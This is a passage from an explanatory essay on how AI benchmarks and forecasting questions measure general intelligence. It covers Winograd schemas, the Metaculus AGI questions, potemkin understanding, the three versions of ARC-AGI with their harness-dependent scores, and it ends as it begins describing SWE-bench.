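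Their best argument is that the schemas cover too little of common sense. The schemas touch on physical and social situations, but only one involves reasoning about what other people know or believe, and they hardly deal with crafts or farming. Even a perfect score obtained without shortcuts would therefore be weak evidence of common sense in general. This problem, called construct underrepresentation, already existed in 2012, before any model came close to passing.

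The evidence that the winning models lacked common sense is less convincing. Kocijan and colleagues cite mistakes by speech transcribers, vision systems and robots, but these are not the systems that passed. They also rely on an analysis by Elazar and colleagues, but acknowledge that it covers only models trained on labelled examples. Their most relevant evidence is that models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for that choice.

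Kocijan and colleagues also suggest that a fine-tuned model might know that small things fit into large containers but be able to use this only to resolve pronouns. Sakaguchi and colleagues report a result that counts against this. RoBERTa, fine-tuned only on WinoGrande, scored 84% on COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, where guessing gives 50%. This is some evidence of convergent validity, although COPA may have artefacts too. After further training, the model also scored 86% on a true-or-false benchmark whose test items came from unpublished schemas. Always giving the more common answer on that benchmark would score 65%, and memory of published answers can't explain the model's higher score.

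### A flawed test or a partial capability

The test may have been flawed, and models may still have acquired part of the capability. Researchers can find out how far each is true by changing the items without changing the knowledge they require. If a model relies on shortcuts, its score should fall when researchers reword the sentences, swap the names or write new schemas, while people's scores should stay about the same. Kocijan and colleagues report that swapping the two candidates lowered the scores of neural systems but did not affect the rule-based program that scored 57%. Shortcuts therefore explained at least some of the success at that stage.

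Such changes need care because they can introduce new clues. The *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes an item that the translators reworded because a literal translation would have given a grammatical hint. Using new schemas would be simpler. Davis wrote sixty in 2015 and was still keeping them unpublished when *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* appeared. They would be a good test of a current model only as long as they stayed unpublished.

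Later models have partly answered the objection about training. Elazar and colleagues had argued that a model should get its common sense from somewhere other than practice on the test, and GPT-4 appears to have done so. It scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples in its prompt, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). However, researchers usually report WinoGrande results on the 1,267 validation questions because the test answers are secret. The validation answers are public, so a model may have been trained on them.

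Newer questions show that models' common sense remains uneven. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight leading models on 100 short questions that it describes as trivially easy for people. The best model scored 80.3%, and the average score in the hardest of the 20 categories was 40%. The paper attributes the errors to rules of thumb that usually work but fail on these questions. If a near-human score on Winograd-style problems showed human common sense, the best models should miss very few questions of this kind. The best of the eight missed about one in five, too many for a capability that requires reliable success.

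*BrainBench* builds each category around a particular way language models go wrong, so the best model would probably score above 80% on everyday questions that weren't chosen to be hard for machines. To estimate how often a model lacks common sense in ordinary use, researchers would need to sample questions from that use and have people answer the same questions for comparison.

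## Metaculus questions that combine several tests

Any single test may have a shortcut that its designers missed, so it seems sensible to require a system to pass several tests of different kinds. Two well-known questions on the forecasting site Metaculus do this, and people often quote their forecast dates as predictions of when AGI will arrive.

### The conditions and what they guard against

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020. Its author, who appears on the site as Anthony, chose four tasks that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete. One system has to:

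- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

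The first two conditions presumably test conversation and common sense, and the third adds mathematics and reading a printed page. The limit on SAT exams makes it harder for a system to pass by recalling old papers. The 75th percentile is an odd threshold for an easy task, since three quarters of the students who take the exam score below it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player searches a maze of rooms and scores few points along the way, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance. The 100-hour limit excludes programs that need the equivalent of years of play.

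A programmer could meet all four conditions by combining four specialised programs with a switch that detects which test is under way. Both Metaculus questions therefore require a "unified" system. In the wording that Manifold reproduces, this means a single system applicable to many problems, not a bundle of parts specialised for the listed tasks.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* followed in August 2020 with harder tasks, which only some people need to be able to complete. The table lists its conditions and the likely purpose of each, using the conditions recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and in a blog post stored on Longterm Wiki.

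| Condition | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | Conversation that survives deliberate probing |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people | Physical skill |
| Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large collection of exam questions | Broad knowledge, with no very weak subject |
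| Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems with its first answer | Exact problem solving |

This question can be settled by a demonstration that one system meets every condition, by a confident and credible statement from its developers that it could, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The date that counts is the day somebody first described the system publicly, so a committee could decide in 2028 that a general AI system had existed since 2026.

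The system must pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough, so the terms are less strict in this respect than they look. A system that passes one such test in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

### How much the extra tests add

Take again the weak test that capable systems pass 90% of the time and incapable ones half the time, so that a pass raises a probability of 0.2 only to 0.31. If there are four such tests, and passing one makes an incapable system no more likely to pass another, it passes all four with probability

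0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. A capable system passes all four 66% of the time. The likelihood ratio is now 10.5, and passing all four raises the probability to 0.72. Four weak tests have become one fairly good one.

The calculation holds only if incapable systems' results on the four tests are independent. Suppose instead that half of these systems have trained on so much similar material that they pass each test 90% of the time, while the other half pass each test 10% of the time. The average pass rate on each test is still 50%, but 33% of incapable systems now pass all four.

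| | Capable systems pass | Incapable systems pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All four, independent | 66% | 6% | 10.5 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| All four, with a shared shortcut | 66% | 33% | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If the same shortcut works on all four tests, passing all four is hardly better evidence of the capability than passing one. Failing the combined requirement is also weaker evidence that a system lacks the capability than failing a single test would be, because a capable system could fail any one of the four by mistake.

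The first three conditions of the weak question probably lie nearer the last row than the middle one. A language model meets all three largely through what it learned from text, so whatever inflates its score on one is likely to inflate the others. *Montezuma's Revenge* and the model car in the second question require something else. These two conditions supply much of the independent evidence, though commentators tend to find them eccentric.

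Another difficulty is that developers build many systems, and the question resolves as soon as one passes. If ten incapable systems each have a 6% chance of passing all four independent tests, there is about a 48% chance that at least one does.

### Three conditions out of four

In March 2026 Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick drew attention to a post by Stefan Schubert about the weak question. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarises the claim that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition, and that only the Atari game remained. Mollick had posted the same tally in February, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

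The tally is too generous to GPT-3, which scored just under 90% even on the original Winograd schemas, while the condition requires a more robust set. UNICORN, which is not the system in the tally, did pass the 90% mark on WinoGrande.

GPT-4's mathematics score was well above the 75th percentile that the question requires. Both summaries misstate this condition as 75% accuracy, which measures the share of correct answers rather than rank among candidates. The real obstacle is the limit of ten training exams. Outsiders cannot check whether GPT-4 met it, because OpenAI has not published what the model trained on.

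Whether GPT-4.5 met the remaining condition depends on what sort of Turing test the Loebner medal implies. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus' administrators interpreted it using old contest transcripts, in which judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. The interrogators whom GPT-4.5 fooled in San Diego mostly made small talk, so a strict referee could reasonably ask for tougher questioning.

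Even if all three claims are right, they are about three different models. If ten incapable systems each independently had a 50% chance of passing any given test, the chance that every one of three tests would be passed by at least one system is 99.7%. Passes by different models are therefore almost no evidence of generality, and the "unified" clause rules out combining them.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question has been resolved "in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and of Agent57, a program that learned to play Atari games. It says the question remains open because of the game and the "unified" clause. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet no for the same two reasons. But GPT-3 could not learn the game and Agent57 could not hold a conversation, so the pair should not count as one general system.

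Forecasters may not regard Montezuma's Revenge as the main obstacle to resolving the weak question. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, compared with 100 hours in the weak question. In November 2025 its median date was 29 April 2026, nearly eighteen months before the weak question's median at about that time. Anyone who thought that only the game remained should have expected the weak question to resolve first, because its limit is looser. However, only 62 people had forecast the game question, compared with about 1,700 for the weak question, and they had been too optimistic before. In March 2025 the game question's median date was June 2025.

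Metaculus still listed both general AI questions as open in 2026, and there seems to be no later report that either has resolved.

A related Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. It resolved as "Ambiguous", with a closing date in March 2025. The question depended on an organisation continuing to hold the contest, which had lapsed. The weak question avoids this problem by asking for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody now has to decide what type that was.

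### An exam written for people

The SAT condition expresses a machine's score as a percentile among students, so readers may assume the machine can do what students with that score can do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain what would have to be true for that inference to hold in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

They start from why exams can be short. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and each way produces a regular pattern of mistakes. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner, and one well-chosen question exposes the error. Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually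 hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in the keystone set S correctly also interprets the concept correctly. But if F_l, the set of interpretations that language models can hold, includes one that no person would hold, a model may answer every question in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They state that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h, where F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, though it is enough for F_l to contain nothing outside F_h.

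A model that does well on one SAT paper should do well on the next, but its score may not show that it can use the same concepts outside the exam.

To find out how often this step fails, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to judge whether examples were genuine, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

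| Task, after a correct definition | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper reports 0.55 for classification, which is twice the error rate. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 equal chance performance. The table gives the result without the doubling.

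In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme would be unlikely to make that mistake and then immediately recognize it. This suggests that the model's grasp of the concept was inconsistent, not that it was consistently following a wrong rule.

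A second experiment needed no human markers. After a model answered a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded the answers in a separate session. In some runs the researchers asked it for a slightly wrong answer, so that a model that approved everything would not look consistent. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling). In the paper's example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and marked its own answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the overall rate as a lower bound, since a model can also approve its own mistakes. But some disagreements may be slips in performance,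 which are weak evidence about whether the model has the concept.

This is good evidence that a correct definition meant much less from those models than it would from a person, but weaker evidence against human exams in general. The researchers give examples of errors that people who understand a concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. Plenty of students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, so a decent exam asks candidates to use a concept. The SAT's mathematics section, for example, consists of problems to solve.

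Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection. They simulated a longer keystone, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found only modest gains. But they counted a model as successful only if it answered all ten further questions correctly, which a system that is right 90% of the time would do only 35% of the time.

The paper did not test SAT mathematics, and developers have since replaced all seven models it tested, so only its argument is useful for the weak question. We learn little about a model from its percentile among students until somebody has checked how the model goes wrong, and the question's condition doesn't require that check.

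### Why the median moved later

When the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 opened, the median date on the Metaculus question was 18 October 2025. By February 2025, the median date was two years later than that. Although language models had improved greatly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Mollick also observed in a March 2026 post that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before its release.

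| Date of archived copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

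These figures are rough. Another copy stored in February 2025 gives April 2030 for the first general AI question, and another from July 2026 gives August 2028 for the weak one. The weak question's shift from 2025 to 2027 or later is large enough to need an explanation, but small movements in the table are not.

Part of the change in the median is due to time passing. In February 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system would arrive before 25 December 2025. Once that date passed without one, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have had to spread all the probability over later dates. The new median would then have been the date by which forecasters had previously given a 62.5% chance of arrival. The old median was October 2027 and the old upper quartile was March 2032, so if the probability rose evenly between them, the new median would have been about January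 2030. The medians recorded in 2026 are earlier, so forecasters seem to have treated that year's progress as a reason to expect the milestone sooner.

The passage of time explains less of the first shift, because in February 2025 the old median was still eight months away. Forecasters may have started reading the conditions more strictly. They may also have realized that someone has to run the tests, and that a company with a strong model gains little from having it explore 24 rooms of a 1984 video game or from proving how few SAT papers it trained on. To that extent, the median is a forecast of whether and when someone will run the tests, and better models don't make that happen sooner.

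### Quoting the headline

Few people who cite the question mention any of this. The weak question was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so for a time its date was Metaculus' date for AGI. The later title is more modest. People still cite the date as a forecast of a machine that can do most of what people do, although none of the four conditions tests whether a system can do a week's work in an office.

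A reader could also make the opposite mistake. Seeing that the question is still open, they might conclude that AI systems remain narrow, when the only thing missing could be a short test on an Atari game.

Either error is hard to correct for because nobody knows how many forecasters have read the conditions. Those who answer the headline are predicting something broader than those who answer the text, and the published median mixes the two. The harder question has the same problem. A very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question would not deserve the name AGI. The market's creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still meet every condition.

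Some readers have lost all patience with detailed resolution terms. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

Leaving AGI undefined is worse than defining it by a set of tests. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), examines the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich that makes predictions for the coming year and scores them afterwards. The October 2026 edition ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI, and Lee points out that it is unclear what the prediction could be scored against. By contrast, an expert panel called LEAP specifies systems that surpass the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. People will still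 argue about whether a system meets that definition, but they can argue from evidence.

Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was to resolve on the agreement of "industry experts". One user declined to bet because they considered such experts biased and the market's creator had not defined the milestone. Explicit conditions would have given the user and the creator something to bet on.

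These questions also let readers check and correct a claim of success. Anyone can look up GPT-3's score, see that it is below 90%, and remove that item from Mollick's tally. The *State of AI Report* applies a useful rule to its own past predictions, judging each one on all its conditions and not just the easiest. Under that rule, three models that each meet a different condition do not resolve the weak AGI question.

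## ARC-AGI and tests of learning something new

Each condition in the Metaculus questions names its task years in advance, so developers can prepare for it. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that because of such preparation, skill at a known task reveals little about intelligence. He proposed testing how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen before.

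### Skill that training data can buy

Chollet imagined a program that stores many situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited training data, it could play any video game well, because it would always have a similar situation stored. Unlike Block's conversation machine, it would not need an impossibly large store, because one entry covers many similar situations. More data would make the program better at that game but not at learning anything else. Developers can increase a program's skill in this way, or by writing their own knowledge into it, as the builders of Deep Blue did.

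His real example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top Dota 2 players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill over the same range of unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. The comparison holds only for that range of tasks, and learning counts for more when the tasks differ more from what the system already knows. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that this definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation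 of it, and a test needs only that weaker claim.

The definition also gave Chollet an answer to people who accused AI's critics of moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck had complained that whenever a program did something new, critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet replied that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, while a program may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers. He concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn many new things. This makes the critics' position consistent, but Chollet's own test has to meet the same standard.

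### One puzzle and two rules that fit it

That test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), consists of 1,000 puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, just over three on average. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules draw only on knowledge Chollet considered nearly innate, such as the fact that objects persist, how to count to about ten, and what it means to be inside something.

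The simple puzzle below is modelled on an item in ConceptARC, a later collection of easier puzzles in the same format. Numbers stand for colours because models usually receive the grids as text.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 3 5 8 | 5 |
| 2 2 7 2 2 | 7 |
| 9 4 1 | 4 |
| 6 1 8 | ? |

Each output is a single cell, so the rule must pick out one colour. "The colour in the middle" fits all three examples and gives 1 for the last row. "The rarest colour" doesn't work, because every colour in the first row appears once.

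But they also fit another rule, in which the answer is the colour that appears least often or, if several tie, the tied colour with the second-lowest number. This rule gives 5, 7 and 4 as well, but it gives 6 for the last row. Somebody looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of it, because colours have no numerical order. If the last row had been 2 6 8, both rules would have given 6, and a solver using the strange rule would have got full marks.

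Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 hidden so that nobody could solve those by hand and write the answers into a program. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop set up to run competitions, now tests competition entries on a fully private set. It tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set, because those questions have to pass through the company's servers and could leak.

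The foundation also limits or reports what each attempt costs, because a system with an unlimited budget can generate and compare thousands of answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

### The first version and o3

In 2019, Chollet thought that a system that solved ARC at a human level could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). He called this "highly speculative" and compared it with Allen Newell's disappointed hopes for chess. He also admitted that nobody had shown that scores predicted anything outside the test, and that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

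The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used a shortcut, solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% that year and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

In December 2024, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles at about $26 a puzzle, which was within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. People charged roughly $5 a puzzle. The higher score passed the 85% required for the competition's main prize, but it cost far more than the rules allowed.

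OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules permitted. The foundation had not tested a version without that training, so it is unclear how much of the score was due to it.

Chollet, who wrote the foundation's report, called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that passing "does not equate to achieving AGI", partly because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He had never promised that it would, and his 2019 claim, about learning a wide range of other tasks from demonstrations, went untested. He instead proposed a new criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

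### The second version and the problem of practice

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, used the same kind of grids as the first version but required longer chains of reasoning. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Its makers presented it as a way to expose the limits of current AI and did not say that a pass would mean AGI. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30%, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%.

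The best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and the leading competition entry that year reached 24%. The blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90% by July 2026. In September, OpenAI itself reported 95%.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the tests, credits the first two versions with detecting the arrival of models that can reason. The foundation thinks these models made AI coding tools useful. It also says that developers' models had overfitted to both versions, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. A hidden puzzle is then rarely very different from one the model has practised on.

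Chollet had warned about gaining skill this way. He tried to prevent it by using puzzles that were hard to generate artificially, but programs can now generate them. For example, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that produces thousands of puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as "recolour whatever is inside the box".

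The foundation has suggestive evidence of overfitting. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although its prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which number stood for which colour. The model had clearly been exposed to ARC data before, but we can't tell from this how many hidden puzzles it would have failed without that exposure. Even so, a score of 95% in 2026 is weaker evidence of fluid reasoning than the same score would have been in May 2025, when developers had had less time to practise.

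### Whether models find the intended rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also asked models to state the rule. The study gave 480 ConceptARC items to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude gave essentially the rule about second-lowest colour numbers, which happened to produce the right answer.

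With text input and a coding tool, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

The gap between people and o3 may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, but the gap would narrow even if only some of them had. People also saw pictures rather than text, so the order of the colour numbers could not have misled them, and nobody has tested how people would do on the text version. The study's main conclusion still holds, because it is only that a high score on the text version doesn't prove humanlike abstraction.

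Scores can also understate what a model grasps, because it can work out the rule and still draw the wrong grid. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced the right grid for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

Mondorf and colleagues built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that works only some of the time. The most accurate model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen must therefore have averaged about five correct grids out of ten on the puzzles it didn't fully solve. Some of those failures will be careless slips and others faulty rules, but the scores alone don't show which are which.

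The researchers also examined the models' internal representations and found that they were similar for puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or removing an object, even when the puzzles' rules differed greatly. The models seem to have formed real abstractions, but mostly not the ones the benchmark was organised around, such as "inside and outside". This study used only models with published weights, and Beger and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, so neither study settles how the best systems of late 2026 solve the puzzles.

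### The third version

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The foundation published 25 of the games and made the 110 hidden ones different and harder so that practice on the public games would help less.

The score measures efficiency. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

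min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, where the score would be 4%, so an AI can succeed slowly on some levels and still have a very low total.

ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on which human player the AI is compared with. At launch, AI systems were compared with the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%. The foundation then switched to roughly the median successful player. In the foundation's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, double the model's earlier score.

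The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but its estimate is a better guide than the 100% to how an ordinary person would score.

Early failures seemed to come from misunderstanding the games. The foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Opus correctly identified in one game that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but didn't infer that it had to aim before pouring. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.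 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7% in September.

The makers had already defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen. They said at launch that beating it would not prove AGI, but that the leaderboard should help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. They privately expected AI to remain less efficient than humans even after it learned to finish the games. But in its better-scoring setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the efficiency prediction failed. It describes the result as a step change but declines to call Astra AGI, because the games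 have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world mostly doesn't.

### Two scores for one model

Astra's 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness. It scored 99.9% on the same hidden games with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The table gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
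|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes and loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and summarizes the older parts of a long game. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so memory explains the gap far better than effort does.

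OpenAI had pointed this out two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. As with the persona in the Turing test games, a different setup changed the same model's score.

The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left the model at 0% on another. The harness contained the researchers' understanding of particular games. In his response to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accordingly ruled out anything built for the benchmark. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them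 along with the cost. The Provider Adapter is allowed under this rule, and it worked on hidden games.

The right score for a forecast depends on what it predicts. A forecast about the rate of progress, or about which company leads, should use the Standard harness because it treats all models alike. The best score on that harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because it mixes the two harnesses.

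For a forecast about what the system can do, the 99.9% score is the better guide. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, and customers get the memory features too, so testing the system without them is poor elicitation. The foundation answers that a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions. That may be true, but a system that fails under them could still be able to learn new games. A forecast that AI would reach 85% on the hidden games by September 2026 was true under one harness and false under the other, so the forecaster needed to name the harness in advance.

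### Moving the goalposts or fixing the test

Each time AI did well on a version of ARC-AGI, the test's makers said that this wasn't AGI and issued a harder one. This is a fair reason to be sceptical of their idea of AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". Under Chollet's 2024 criterion, AGI arrives only when nobody can think of another suitable test. No pass can therefore establish it, and the date depends partly on how inventive test designers are. A low score at launch also means less than headlines suggest, because designers set out to find things that AI does badly.

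The charge applies less to the tests themselves. Chollet listed the first version's likely faults in 2019, when no system was close to passing it. Work on the second version began in 2022, over two years before o3's result, and work on the third started before the second came out. The models' scores of about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 were also informative. If success on the first version had reflected human-level reasoning about new problems, models of that generation should not have scored so low on somewhat longer puzzles that untrained people could solve. The makers later concluded that the hidden puzzles in the first two versions had been too similar to the public ones, so they made the third version's hidden games more different.

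A new version of ARC-AGI can therefore change what people infer from a pass on an older version, but it doesn't change whether the system passed. A forecast about an ARC-AGI-1 score should be judged by the result on ARC-AGI-1.

Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had linked ARC scores to performance outside the test, and none of the replacements has fixed this weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such tests may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle. The foundation's best reply is that coding tools became useful as ARC scores rose, but scores on many other benchmarks rose in the same years.

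For the next generation of tests, the foundation is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Few people could pass a test of either. The case for the first three versions was that ordinary people could do the tasks and machines couldn't. Without that feature, a fourth version would be much harder to defend against the charge that the standard is raised whenever machines meet it.

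## Test scores compared with real software and laboratory work

Programming tests are easier than ARC-AGI to check against real work, because programmers leave records of which changes their colleagues accepted and which programs they released. Several groups have compared such records with what people expected from the test scores, and one team has made a similar comparison for laboratory biology.

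### How SWE-bench marks a patch

The best-known programming benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), reuses fixes that people have already made to public software. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report a fault there as an "issue". A programmer with a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the maintainers who run the project decide whether to merge it into the main code. For each problem, the model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch.

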